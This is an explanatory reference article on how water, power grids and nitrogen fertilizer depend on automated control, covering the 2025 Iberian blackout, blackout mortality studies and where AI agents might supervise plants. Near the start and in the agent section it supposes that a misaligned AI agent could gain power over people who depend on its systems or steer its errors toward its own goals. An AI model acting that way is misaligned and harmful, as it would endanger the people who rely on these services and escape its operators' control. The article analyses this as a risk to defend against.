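# How human survival depends on automated systems that AI may come to run

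## Automatic control, stocks and the time people have when a system stops

Most people get food, safe water, medicine and heat through machinery that runs under automatic control. Pumps fill water towers, compressors keep warehouses cold and breakers protect power lines, mostly without anyone operating them. The computers and networks that monitor and control such equipment are called operational technology. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, all sixteen sectors that the US government counts as critical infrastructure use this technology, including energy, food and agriculture, health care and water.

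For decades, automatic control systems have mostly followed rules that engineers wrote in advance. AI has now begun to help run them, in some cases as AI agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. The harm done when a control system stops depends mainly on stocks, repair times and what people can do by hand. A newer concern is that a misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues something other than what its developers and operators intend, might gain power over people who cannot manage without it.

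### From one pump to a control room

People draw water from a town's tank all day, and a pump refills it. A sensor measures the level. A controller might start the pump when the water falls to two metres and stop it when the water reaches four. The gap between the two levels keeps the pump from starting and stopping constantly, which would wear it out.

This is a control loop. In NIST's description, a sensor sends a measurement to a controller, which works out a command from the measurement and a set point. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, then carries it out. A set point is the value a control system tries to hold, and the tank has a low one and a high one. The loop is closed because the water level feeds back into the next command. An open loop would run the pump on settings chosen in advance, say from midnight to four, whatever the level. In manual mode, a person reads the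 gauge and works the switch.

A person could run this tank without much trouble. Other processes need a speed and regularity that people may be unable to deliver reliably, as NIST points out, so returning to manual control is a much weaker plan for those processes.

The controller is usually a programmable logic controller, or PLC, a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches equipment on and off according to fixed rules. Its memory holds instructions for logic, timing, counting and simple arithmetic. A small installation may consist of a PLC, sensors and motors, and run with hardly any human involvement.

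A water company has many tanks, so it adds a control room. When equipment is scattered over a region, the control room uses a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. In one layout that NIST describes, the control centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends them new set points as required. A refinery or a treatment works, which occupies one site, more often uses a distributed control system for the same job. In both designs, local controllers make the moment-to-moment adjustments, so a tank can go on filling after the control room loses contact with it. The control room staff mostly monitor the process. *Bio-inspired metaheuristic optimization for hierarchical architecture design of industrial control systems* (2026) describes operators in chemical plants and refineries as supervising the process and issuing commands under set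 regulations, rather than controlling it directly.

*Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) sorts the layers of control in a chemical plant by how often they act. The top layer, planning software, calculates the most economical set points every few hours or days. A supervisory layer below it moves the plant towards those set points, usually with a mathematical model that predicts how the plant will respond. The regulatory layer at the bottom acts within seconds and absorbs small disturbances. For the water tank, the planning software might read tomorrow's electricity prices and raise the upper level overnight, when power is cheap. The PLC applies the new number exactly as it applied the old one. The arrangement depends on this, but it also means that equipment that is working properly will carry out a bad set point.

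### Where an AI agent could act

An AI agent could in principle work at any of these layers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with eight US and foreign partner agencies, uses the Purdue Model to show where AI fits. This common map of industrial systems runs from level 0 (sensors and actuators) to level 5 (business networks). Predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3, where they flag odd readings, forecast maintenance and give operators recommendations. Large language models, which take instructions in ordinary language and can drive AI agents, typically stay at levels 4 and 5. They may use data exported from the control network, but an agent at those levels can affect the pump only through the people who read its output.

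*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that work in a plant's supervisory layer and deal with faults for which nobody wrote a rule. The agent receives a description of the fault and knowledge about the plant, then proposes a new operating mode or new set points. A separate validator checks the proposal against the plant's rules or in a simulation. If the validator rejects it, the agent gets the reason and tries again, until it reaches a fixed limit and an engineered fallback takes over. Conventional controllers run the fast loops throughout. According to the tutorial, language models are unsuitable as direct controllers because they are stochastic and may name components that do not exist or ignore the limits of an actuator. A model in the cloud is also too slow for tasks that need a reaction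 in milliseconds, though it can be used for supervisory tasks that allow tens of seconds per decision.

*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) divides the work in much the same way, with agents handling production planning and exceptions and PLCs handling repetitive work. Some experimenters have instead given a language model the PLC's job. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a heating and ventilation experiment in which the model read the sensor values at every step and responded with a thermostat or fan setting. Buildings warm and cool slowly, so a bad setting probably does less harm there than in a faster process.

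Designers who let an agent change set points tend to limit what it can do. In *Narrow and Deep* (2026), which uses a commercial air-handling plant of the kind that serves industrial dry rooms, every command from the agent goes through one write path. Software on that path checks, among other things, whether the item is on an allowed list, whether the value is in a permitted range and whether a person has recently given the plant a command. It records both refusals and accepted changes. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) has its models supervise a simulated chemical plant with fixed interlocks, which halt the plant regardless of what anyone has decided, for instance when the reactor passes 3,000 kilopascals or 175 °C. Such limits stop gross errors better than subtle ones. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a temperature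 target that is in the valid range but that the plant can never reach, because its cooling already runs at full capacity. A range check would accept that target, and only a simulation would catch the error.

An agent differs from fixed-rule automation in several ways. A PLC issues the same command whenever its readings and internal state are the same, and an engineer can read its rules in advance. Developers usually build some randomness into language models, as CISA notes, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Plain text can also define an agent's behaviour. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a user without programming skills reconfigures an agent by editing its prompt. A provider may also change a cloud model without notice, so Vyas and colleagues recommend that plants fix the model version and log it with every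 decision.

The same openness is why anyone would want an agent. Suppose the tank's level sensor sticks at three metres. That reading is within bounds, so the PLC leaves the pump off until the tank runs dry. An agent could compare the reading with the falling pressure in the mains and start the pump, or it could misjudge the pressure and flood the site. A misaligned agent's mistakes could also serve a goal of its own, whereas the PLC has no aim beyond its rules.

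### What one system needs from another

One system depends on another when it cannot do its work without what the other supplies. The dependency often runs both ways. Water companies need electricity for their pumps, and many power stations need water for steam and cooling. The usual classification, from Steven Rinaldi, James Peerenboom and Terrence Kelly's *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (2001), has four classes.

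A physical dependency exists where one system needs the material output of another. A coal-fired power station, for example, needs the railway that brings its coal. A cyber dependency exists where a system needs information that arrives over a network, as a power grid needs the data in its SCADA system. A geographic dependency comes from location alone. If a power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same bridge, damage to the bridge can cut both, even though neither affects the other in normal use. Logical dependency covers every other link, and usually involves a human decision. For example, when petrol is cheap, more holidaymakers drive and the roads fill up.

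Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, criticize analysts for using the logical class of dependencies as a catch-all for "human factors" and rarely including it in their assessments. They write that cyber dependencies act on operations and control systems, while logical ones act at the management level. AI agents fit this division badly. An agent that only writes a water company's set points creates a cyber dependency. If it also orders chlorine and schedules repair crews, the company relies on it for decisions in the logical class, which people were assumed to make.

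A hidden dependency is one that is cheap or unnoticed in normal times but has no quick substitute when it fails. *System and Sector Interdependencies* recounts a US presidential commission's 1997 warning that technical complexity could leave links between infrastructures unrecognised until a major failure. Many of these links are further up the supply chain than direct suppliers. *Managing Critical Infrastructure Interdependence through Economic Input-Output Methods* traced purchases through models of the US economy and found upstream links between transport and power generation up to ten times as large as the direct ones. This is good evidence that infrastructures depend on more than their direct suppliers. It is weaker evidence about survival, because these models measure links in money, and a plant can stop for lack of a part that costs very little.

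Petit and Phillips observe in *Critical Infrastructure Dependencies* that sites tend to have similar emergency plans for backup power: a generator with three or four days of fuel, and an agreement for priority refuelling. These sites hardly need the fuel supplier on a normal day, but when a whole region loses power, they all need refuelling in the same week.

### Counting the days

How soon a failure causes harm depends on the buffer, the stock on hand measured in days of normal demand. In *Analyzing Water/Wastewater Infrastructure Interdependencies*, Gillette, Fisher and colleagues explain that a waterworks with a large store of chlorine can withstand a short interruption in deliveries, but its electric pumps stop as soon as the power does. They add that deregulation and mergers removed spare capacity that had once absorbed shocks.

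How long facilities can run on backup power varies widely. Argonne National Laboratory analysed 3,174 surveys of US facilities from 2011 to 2014 in *Onsite and Electric Power Backup Capabilities at Critical Infrastructure Facilities*. The median backup generator could run for 72 hours on the fuel at the site, and about 22 percent could run for more than five days. The average was around 490 hours because a few sites reported practically unlimited running time. Many of the generators with the longest running times use natural gas, and those on piped gas depend on the pipeline instead of the power line. All 167 water treatment facilities in the survey needed outside electricity for their core operations, and 11 percent had neither their own generation nor a backup. Owners took part voluntarily, so the results may overstate how well prepared US facilities are overall.

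Restoration time is how long a failed system takes to return to normal output. Manual fallback is the share of normal output that people can keep up without the automated system. Petit and Phillips similarly record how long each facility can go without a supply before the impact is severe, and what percentage of its operations can continue with and without backup. The formula below is this reference's own, cruder version of that idea, and later sections use it to compare very different systems on one scale.

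Let an outage last R days, let m be the manual fallback and let B be the buffer in days. Each day people need one day's worth of supply and manual work provides m of it, so the shortfall is 1 − m per day, or (1 − m)R over the whole outage. The stock covers the first B of that. What remains is the unmet need U, in days of normal demand:

U = max(0, (1 − m)R − B)

The "max" is there only to keep U from going negative when the stock outlasts the outage. With R = 5, m = 0.5 and B = 2, the shortfall is 2.5 days' worth of water, the stock covers 2, and U = 0.5. People have B / (1 − m) days before anyone goes short, which is four days here. On the fifth day the tank is empty and the town gets half its usual water.

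| Case | R | m | B | Days until shortage | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| No manual fallback | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| No stock | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Outage twice as long | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| One more day of stock | 5 | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

Doubling the outage multiplies the unmet need by six. Gillette and colleagues say more generally that the impact of an outage does not grow in proportion to its length, and they use a "critical outage time" after which the consequences become very significant. They also treat the length of an outage as a probability distribution, which represents the uncertainty better than a single value of R. The formula captures the threshold, but U rises linearly with the length of the outage after that point, and the harm to people very likely does not.

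B measures the buffer in days of normal demand. Petit and Phillips mention a generator that can run a plant at only 50 percent of production, so three days of fuel for that generator count as a buffer of 1.5 days.

The formula leaves out rationing. If the town in the worked example cut its water use by a tenth from the first morning, the stock would last exactly five days. People would still go without half a day's water in total, but spreading the loss over the five days would be much easier to bear than losing half of the last day's supply.

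The formula also treats the stock as if everyone shared it. Suppose half the households hold four days' supply and the other half hold none, so the average is still two days. The first group never goes short, the second lacks 2.5 days' worth, and the average unmet need is 1.25 days' worth, two and a half times the formula's answer.

For AI, the formula's most serious omission is damage to equipment. The formula assumes that a system stops without damage and later resumes at full output. A controller that acts wrongly before it stops can wreck a pump, and R then becomes the time it takes to get a new one. It can also spoil the stock. If a wrong chlorine dose makes the stored water undrinkable, B falls from two days to zero and the unmet need rises from 0.5 to 2.5, even if the outage is no longer.

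## Electricity, the input that all the other systems share

Pumps, compressors and controllers all run on electricity. A water company can keep a day's supply in a tower, but the electricity grid stores almost none of what it delivers, so power stations have to produce electricity at almost exactly the rate people use it, second by second.

### Why supply and demand must match

Most power stations use steam, gas or falling water to drive a heavy rotating generator. On an alternating-current grid these generators turn in step, and their common speed sets the frequency, which is 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America. When customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the extra energy comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When customers draw less, the frequency rises.

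ERCOT's *Inertia* (2018), a primer from the Texas grid operator, describes this store of motion with a constant H, the kinetic energy of a machine at normal speed divided by its rated power. H comes out in seconds. It is the time for which the machine could deliver its rated power from its rotation alone. Let E be the kinetic energy of all the connected machines, f₀ the normal frequency and ΔP the shortfall in power. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the frequency at first changes at the rate

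df/dt = −f₀ ΔP / (2E)

Suppose a European grid, which runs at 50 hertz, supplies 30 gigawatts (GW) and its spinning machines hold 150 GW-seconds of kinetic energy. If a 2 GW power station fails, the frequency starts to fall at 50 × 2 / (2 × 150), or 0.33 hertz per second. With half the kinetic energy, it would fall twice as fast. On the Texas grid run by ERCOT, the total kinetic energy varies by hour and season, depending on which generators are running. Solar panels connect through power electronics and normally add none.

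*Project Inertia Phase II* (2023), published by the association of European transmission operators (ENTSO-E), treats any frequency below 47.5 or above 51.5 hertz as a blackout risk. By the time the example grid slows to 47.5 hertz, its machines have lost just under a tenth of their kinetic energy. That energy would supply the missing 2 GW for about seven seconds, or the whole demand for half a second, so B, as defined for the water tank, is close to zero. Batteries and pumped-storage reservoirs can supply part of the demand for hours, but only if their controls respond within those few seconds.

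### The controls, from seconds to hours

Inertia acts instantly and needs no controller, but it only slows the fall in frequency. Automatic frequency response then stops the fall, usually within seconds. Each participating power station has a governor, a device that measures the frequency at the station and opens the steam or water valve further as the frequency drops, without needing a message from a control room. The station supplies extra power only while the frequency is low, so the grid settles slightly below 50 hertz.

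Central generation control removes the remaining error. Every few seconds, a computer in the control room checks the frequency and the power flows to neighbouring grids against their set points, then sends new output targets to selected power stations. Over several minutes, this brings the frequency back to normal and frees the governors to respond to the next fault.

Dispatch is slower still. Every few minutes, and also hours or a day ahead, software chooses the cheapest set of power stations that can meet forecast demand without overloading any line. Dispatchers also hold some capacity in reserve, normally enough to cover the sudden loss of the largest single source. Grid control rooms have adopted AI mainly for this slower work, such as forecasting.

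With that reserve, a grid can lose one power station without customers noticing. In July 2026 an intrusion reportedly shut a British power plant for four days. The government said the plant was a small-scale generator and that the wider energy system was never at risk, according to the Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). It nevertheless briefed energy company chiefs on protecting their sites, according to Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*. The public still did not know what type of plant it was in late August, when Sabin (2026) wrote about it in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*. The case is evidence that someone can stop a generator from outside, but it provides very little evidence about whether anyone could stop a grid.

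When a loss is larger than the reserve, automatic equipment disconnects blocks of customers to bring demand down to the remaining supply, which is called load shedding. In Britain in August 2019, load shedding after a frequency event cut off more than a million customers for nearly an hour, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). The rest of the country kept its power. In Texas in 2021, operators had to order cuts that lasted for days.

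### How protection can spread a failure

Protective relays are faster than any of these controls except inertia. A relay measures the current, voltage or frequency at one place and opens a breaker, often within a tenth of a second, if the value passes a threshold. This protects equipment, because too much voltage breaks down insulation and the wrong speed can crack turbine blades. A generator that disconnects in time can run again the same day, while a wrecked one may be out of service for a year.

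A grid can collapse even when every relay works as designed, because each relay protects one piece of equipment and leaves the rest of the grid to take on its work. If an overloaded line disconnects, its current moves to neighbouring lines and may overload them. If a generator disconnects because the frequency is low, the power shortfall grows and the frequency falls faster.

Voltage can set off the same kind of cascade. Unlike frequency, it differs from place to place, and operators manage it with reactive power, which flows back and forth in every cycle between generators and the electric and magnetic fields of lines and equipment, doing no net work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lines that carry little current supply reactive power, so UKERC expects high voltages on sunny days, when local solar panels meet much of the demand and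 less current flows through the long-distance lines. Shunt reactors, which are large coils, absorb reactive power, and generators can supply or absorb it.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

A blackout across all of mainland Spain and Portugal cut power to more than 50 million people on a mild Monday. ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts, led by two from grid operators that the blackout had not affected. The times below are local and follow the panel's findings, as reported in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

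| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power swings back and forth 0.63 times a second, mainly in Iberia |
| 12:19–12:22 | A slower swing, 0.2 times a second, runs across the continental grid |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise; large renewable plants in Spain reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with a loss of 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
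| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops and the system collapses |

The swings contributed to the blackout indirectly. Operators damped them by cutting exports and connecting more lines, as their joint protocol prescribed. These steps left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

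Several weaknesses then combined. Under Spanish rules, renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When they cut output at 12:32, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose further. Conventional power stations were supposed to regulate voltage, but several large ones met their reference value less than 75 percent of the time, and the rules set no financial penalty for that. Staff switched the shunt reactors by hand. They had disconnected some when voltages dipped during the swings. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was in use, and nobody could connect the rest in time.

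The highest voltage allowed on the Spanish network was also almost the same as the voltage at which plants could disconnect. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts, against 420 in most of Europe, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Some plants had relays set to disconnect them at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, or without the delay that would have kept them connected through a brief spike. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that the transformer near Granada disconnected when the voltage on its transmission side was 417.9 kilovolts, below even the 420-kilovolt limit. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the others.

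Load shedding started as designed but did not help. Engineers had built it for power shortages, in which the frequency falls first. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. In the panel's simulations, Iberia would have fallen out of step even with much more inertia, which some commentators had blamed the blackout on lacking. The way renewable plants were set up was one of the main causes, but UKERC's argument that they could control voltage and nobody had required them to seems right. The Spanish grid operator had already noticed this and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change. Small wind and solar units totalling 208 MW reduced output or disconnected for reasons that are still unknown, and Gouverneur reports that the panel had great difficulty getting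 good data from several Spanish companies.

The grid collapsed 27 seconds after the first disconnection. The cloud-based agents that Vyas and colleagues describe, which may need tens of seconds per decision, would have had time for one decision or perhaps two. The relay thresholds, the fixed ratio and the manual switching were all in place beforehand, so an AI agent that could change such settings would probably matter more to grid safety than one that tried to intervene during a collapse. Such an agent could do harm without being misaligned, since no one in Spain had intended the collapse.

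### Restarting a dead grid

A large power station needs electricity to start, and its pumps, fans and controls normally draw this from the grid. After a total blackout, operators must either bring in power from a neighbouring grid that still has it or use a black start, in which a station starts from its own battery, diesel generator or falling water. Hydroelectric stations suit this well because they need little power to open their gates.

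The first station energises a line to a second one and supplies a few customers, and together they form an electrical island. Operators then add customers in small blocks, because an island has very little inertia. If a hydroelectric station with 600 megawatt-seconds of kinetic energy is connected to a suburb that draws 20 MW, the formula gives an initial fall in frequency of 0.83 hertz per second. That is two and a half times as fast as in the 30 GW grid above when it lost a 2 GW power station. The suburb may also draw more than usual, because all its refrigerators have warmed up and start at once. Once two islands are stable, operators match their frequencies and timing before joining them.

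France and Morocco helped restore power in Iberia. The relays that cut the lines to France had kept the blackout from spreading to the rest of Europe, and one of those lines was live again at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse (ENTSO-E, 2025). Power from Morocco followed at 13:04. Spanish hydroelectric stations also began black starts, but attempts to build power islands failed in Galicia, Cantabria, Andalusia and several other areas, and operators had to re-energise those areas from neighbouring ones. In Portugal, two stations completed black starts only at 16:11 and 17:26, after earlier attempts failed. A line from Spain reached the Portuguese grid at 18:36 and sped up the restoration.

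Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22, nearly twelve hours after the collapse, and Spain's at about 04:00, after fifteen and a half hours. Customers can still be without power after the substation that supplies them is live again. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that 99.95 percent of demand had been restored by 07:00.

The panel found that telephones had failed at distribution companies and power stations, that some black-start units would not start, and that solar plants outside the operators' control had destabilized the small islands. It recommended realistic black-start tests every three years, at least 24 hours of voice communication that does not depend on public networks, and automatic switching of shunt reactors. ENTSO-E (2026) says the technology for all these recommendations already exists.

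This was a fairly mild case, with little damage to equipment and a working grid nearby. If a fault destroys large transformers, which step the voltage up and down between power stations, lines and towns, the restoration time R may rise from hours to many months. The largest transformers weigh hundreds of tonnes, manufacturers build them to order, and delivery commonly takes more than a year. Spares and alternative routes can shorten the outage for many customers, but a grid that has lost several transformers in one region may have to ration power until new ones arrive.

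### How long the backups last

Mobile networks are among the first services to fail. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found that around 20 percent of British mast sites have at least one hour of backup power and only 5 percent have six hours or more, as ISPreview reported. In an outage of up to about an hour, some two thirds of the population could still make emergency calls, partly because a phone can use any available network for them. An earlier estimate in Ofcom's *Mobile RAN power resilience* put the cost of one hour's backup across all four networks at £0.9 billion to £1.8 billion. Even a mast with six hours of backup would have been out of service for more than half of the Spanish restoration, when repair crews and patients most needed to make calls.

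Hospitals are much better off. The Joint Commission, the main hospital accreditor in the United States, requires them to plan for 96 hours without outside help (*Emergency Generator*). These plans may rely on fuel deliveries or reduced power use instead of 96 hours of stored fuel. Michigan's licensing department, LARA, asks for at least 24 hours of fuel on the premises in *Emergency Fuel and Water Supply for Hospitals*. A hospital with that much fuel could outlast a blackout like Spain's, but in a regional outage of several days it would depend on fuel trucks that many other sites also want.

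Backup power varies among water pumping stations. The typical backup generator in Argonne's survey had three days of fuel, but some water plants had no backup at all. During an outage, a town whose pumps have no generator has only the water already in its towers, and residents of tall buildings can lose even that. According to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*, the pumps that lift drinking water stopped in buildings of more than six floors during the 2003 New York blackout.

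Many people use medical equipment at home, but few homes have backup power. In New York City, 7.6 percent of households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*, and in some neighbourhoods the share is nearly 17 percent.

### What blackouts do to health

The best-known estimate of deaths comes from that same New York blackout, on 14 and 15 August 2003. Anderson and Bell (2012) fitted a statistical model to the city's deaths from 1987 to 2005, adjusting for weather, season and long-term trends, and estimated how much mortality rose during the blackout. Deaths from accidents rose by 122 percent (95 percent confidence interval 28 to 287) and deaths from disease by 25 percent (12 to 41), or about 90 extra deaths in total.

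*Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, a review, adds that people aged 65 to 74 were most at risk. It lists possible reasons, including stopped lifts and subways, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies. Heat may also have contributed, but accounts of the weather differ. The city's health department puts temperatures that day above 90 °F (32 °C), while *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, a study of Tokyo, describes the evening as generally moderate.

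The interval for accidents is so wide because Anderson and Bell studied only one two-day blackout. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, also object that studies of this design have to assume the association is causal to turn it into a number of deaths. They instead trained a model on data from 2010 to 2024 and predicted how many people would have died in Spain and Portugal without the blackout.

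In Spain they found 167 extra deaths over three days, with a 95 percent credible interval of 28 to 300, mostly among women aged 85 and over. Officials had confirmed seven. Portugal showed no clear increase. Over the full week the Spanish excess was no longer distinguishable from zero, perhaps because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. An earlier analysis, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), estimated 147 extra deaths, but its interval ran from −35 to 330, and eleven other days in the comparison period had larger excesses. A modest rise in Spanish deaths seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

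Per head of population, the New York estimate is about three times the Spanish one. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that Iberia's mild weather may explain part of such differences. Deaths also depend on how frail the affected people are. After Hurricane Irma, Florida nursing homes that lost power had about 25 percent higher mortality within seven days than those that kept it, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, though the homes that lost power may also have had worse storm damage. In all these outages, most hospitals still had fuel and help could arrive from outside, so the figures are a poor guide to a national outage lasting weeks or months. Estimates of deaths in such an outage rest on models and judgement.

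## Nitrogen fertilizer, from natural gas to the harvest

Ammonia plants also stop when the power fails, but the lost production doesn't cause hunger right away. Farmers spread the nitrogen fertilizer made from ammonia once or a few times a season, and people eat the grain months later. A very long blackout could therefore still be reducing the food supply a year after it began.

Crops need nitrogen to make protein. Air is 78 percent nitrogen, but the nitrogen atoms are bonded in pairs that crops cannot split. Farmers once relied mostly on manure and on legumes such as clover, whose root bacteria can split the pairs. In 1909 Fritz Haber showed how to combine nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia, and by 1913 Carl Bosch had a factory making it.

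### From gas to urea

The central reaction is N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃, and most of the equipment in an ammonia plant prepares the gases for it. Outside China, the hydrogen usually comes from natural gas, which is mainly methane. The plant first removes sulfur from the gas, because sulfur ruins the later catalysts. It then passes the gas with steam through catalyst-filled tubes in a furnace, at around 800 °C:

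CH₄ + H₂O → CO + 3H₂

One controller holds the ratio of steam to gas, since carbon builds up on the catalyst if there is too little steam. Another adjusts the burners to hold the temperature. A compressor feeds air into the next vessel, where the oxygen burns some of the gas. This provides heat to convert the remaining methane, and the nitrogen stays in the mixture. A controller adjusts the air flow to keep about three parts hydrogen to one part nitrogen.

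Carbon monoxide would poison the final catalyst, so the plant reacts it with more steam to make carbon dioxide and extra hydrogen. It then washes out the carbon dioxide with a solvent and converts the last traces to methane. Analysers check the gas before it goes further.

A large compressor then raises the gas to 100 to 250 times atmospheric pressure, and the gas enters a reactor with an iron catalyst at 400 to 500 °C. The reaction turns four molecules into two and gives off heat, so high pressure and low temperature both favour ammonia. But the reaction is too slow to be useful at low temperatures, so the working temperature is a compromise. Controllers keep each layer of catalyst within a narrow temperature range, for example by mixing in cooler gas.

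Only about a fifth of the gas reacts in one pass. Chilling turns the ammonia into a liquid that drains off, and a compressor sends the rest of the gas round again. The plant bleeds off a little of it all the time, because argon and methane do not react and would otherwise accumulate. If a fraction x reacts in each pass and a fraction r of the unreacted gas returns, the total share converted is

X = x / (1 − r(1 − x))

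With x = 0.2 and r = 0.98, X is about 0.93. Recycling raises the yield from 20 to about 93 percent, but the reactor has to handle 4.6 times as much gas as the plant feeds in.

More than half of the world's ammonia becomes urea, a solid that is easy to ship and store. The plant pumps the ammonia and the carbon dioxide it washed out earlier into a reactor at about 180 °C and high pressure. The two form ammonium carbamate, which loses water and becomes urea. Controllers keep the proportions, temperature and pressure steady, and evaporators remove the water. The finished pellets are 46 percent nitrogen.

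### Trips and restarts

An ammonia plant holds hot, flammable gas under pressure, so it has interlocks that work separately from the ordinary controllers and can shut down part or all of the plant. Engineers call such a shutdown a trip.

When the power or a compressor fails, gas stops flowing through the furnace tubes while the burners keep heating them. Interlocks then cut off the fuel and feed gas, send gas to a flare and usually keep some steam flowing to protect the tubes and catalyst. Springs push the critical valves to their safe positions when the valves lose power or air pressure, so the shutdown does not depend on the grid. The large compressors in many plants run on steam from the plant's own waste heat, so a fault in the furnace can soon stop them too.

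Operators can often restart ammonia production within a day or so if the plant is still hot. A cold plant takes several days, since thick steel has to warm slowly and each stage must produce clean gas before the next can start. Replacing a wrecked compressor or reactor can take many months. Operators can work individual valves by hand, but they could hardly hold hundreds of flows, pressures and temperatures steady at once, so the manual fallback m is close to zero. Storage tanks and warehouses provide a buffer, commonly holding weeks of output, so farmers would probably not notice a blackout as short as Spain's.

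### How many people synthetic nitrogen feeds

*How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) estimated that nitrogen fertilizer was feeding 48 percent of the world's population. The estimate compares the actual population with the number of people that farms could have fed without the fertilizer. That number rests on a guess that better seeds and methods alone would have raised yields by 20 percent between 1950 and 2000.

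In simplified form, if P people are alive and farms without synthetic nitrogen could feed P₀, the share of people who depend on it is 1 − P₀/P. With P = 6.7 billion and P₀ = 3.5 billion, the share is 48 percent. If the other improvements had raised yields by 40 percent instead of 20, P₀ would be about 4.1 billion and the share 39 percent. In *Enriching the Earth* (2001), Vaclav Smil instead traced the nitrogen in people's food back to its sources and arrived at about 40 percent for the 1990s. Hannah Ritchie's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) extended the series to 2015 and still found just under half, or about 3.5 billion people. The share seems to be between about two fifths and a half.

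The estimate compares today's world with one that never had synthetic nitrogen but has much the same diets and farmland. It does not mean that half of humanity would starve if fertilizer plants stopped. In a real shortage, people could eat some of the grain that now feeds animals, and fields would still hold some nitrogen from earlier years. Most people eat some food grown with synthetic fertilizer and some grown without it, so the half fed by fertilizer is not a separate group of people.

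It is also an average, so it is a poor guide to the effect of small losses. The first kilograms of nitrogen on a poor field raise the yield much more than the last kilograms on a rich one. In Arab News' *Fertilizer costs to climb 30% as shipping disruptions strain global farming*, the consultancy Oxford Economics expects that farmers in rich or heavily subsidised markets could use 10 to 15 percent less fertilizer with limited effect on yields. It warns that even small cuts in poorer countries could cause disproportionately large losses.

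### Why a lost shipment shows up at the next harvest

Urea has to reach a port, then a dealer, then a farm before the crop needs it. *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #26* (2026), from the international fertilizer research centre IFDC, notes that farmers often have to apply it within a set period and have few ways to make up for missing it. The crop then needs weeks or months to ripen. If urea doesn't arrive in September, a harvest the following summer may be smaller, and the loss reaches shops later still.

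Grain stocks add to the delay. World cereal stocks usually equal about 30 percent of a year's use, or 110 days. The formula for unmet need applies to food if m is the share of a normal harvest that farmers still bring in and R is one year. A harvest 10 percent below normal leaves a gap of 36.5 days' food, about a third of what the stocks can cover. A harvest 40 percent below normal, which is within the range found in models of worldwide industrial failure, leaves a gap of 146 days and an unmet need of 36 days.

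Farmers know what fertilizer costs, but people in cities can easily overlook their dependence on it because a shortage takes so long to affect them. A city that loses electricity is in crisis within hours, but it may notice nothing unusual for most of a year after an ammonia plant that its food depends on stops. By then, the planting season in which someone could have fixed the problem is over.

### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

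The war in the Gulf, which no AI caused, has tested this dependency on a large scale since early 2026. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, Iran blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. Both blockades were still in force in mid-November, according to Al-Monitor's *UN official urges Iran, US to let fertilisers through Hormuz Strait* (2026).

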